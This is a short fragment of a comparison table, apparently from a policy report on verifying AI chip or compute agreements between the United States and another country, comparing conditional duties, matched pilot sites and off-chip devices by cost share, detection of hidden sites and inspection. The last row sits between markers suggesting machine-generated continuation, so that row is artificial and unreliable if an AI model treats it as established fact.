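| Conditional duty | Yes, once triggered | Equal as a share, heavier for the United States in total | Yes, unless one side hides sites | Depends on the equipment |
| Matched pilots | Yes, at one site each | Yes | Yes, but very little | Yes |
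| Devices outside the chip | Only if both countries require them | Similar cost per site | Yes, at monitored sites | Yes, if both can inspect the glass and guard the site |
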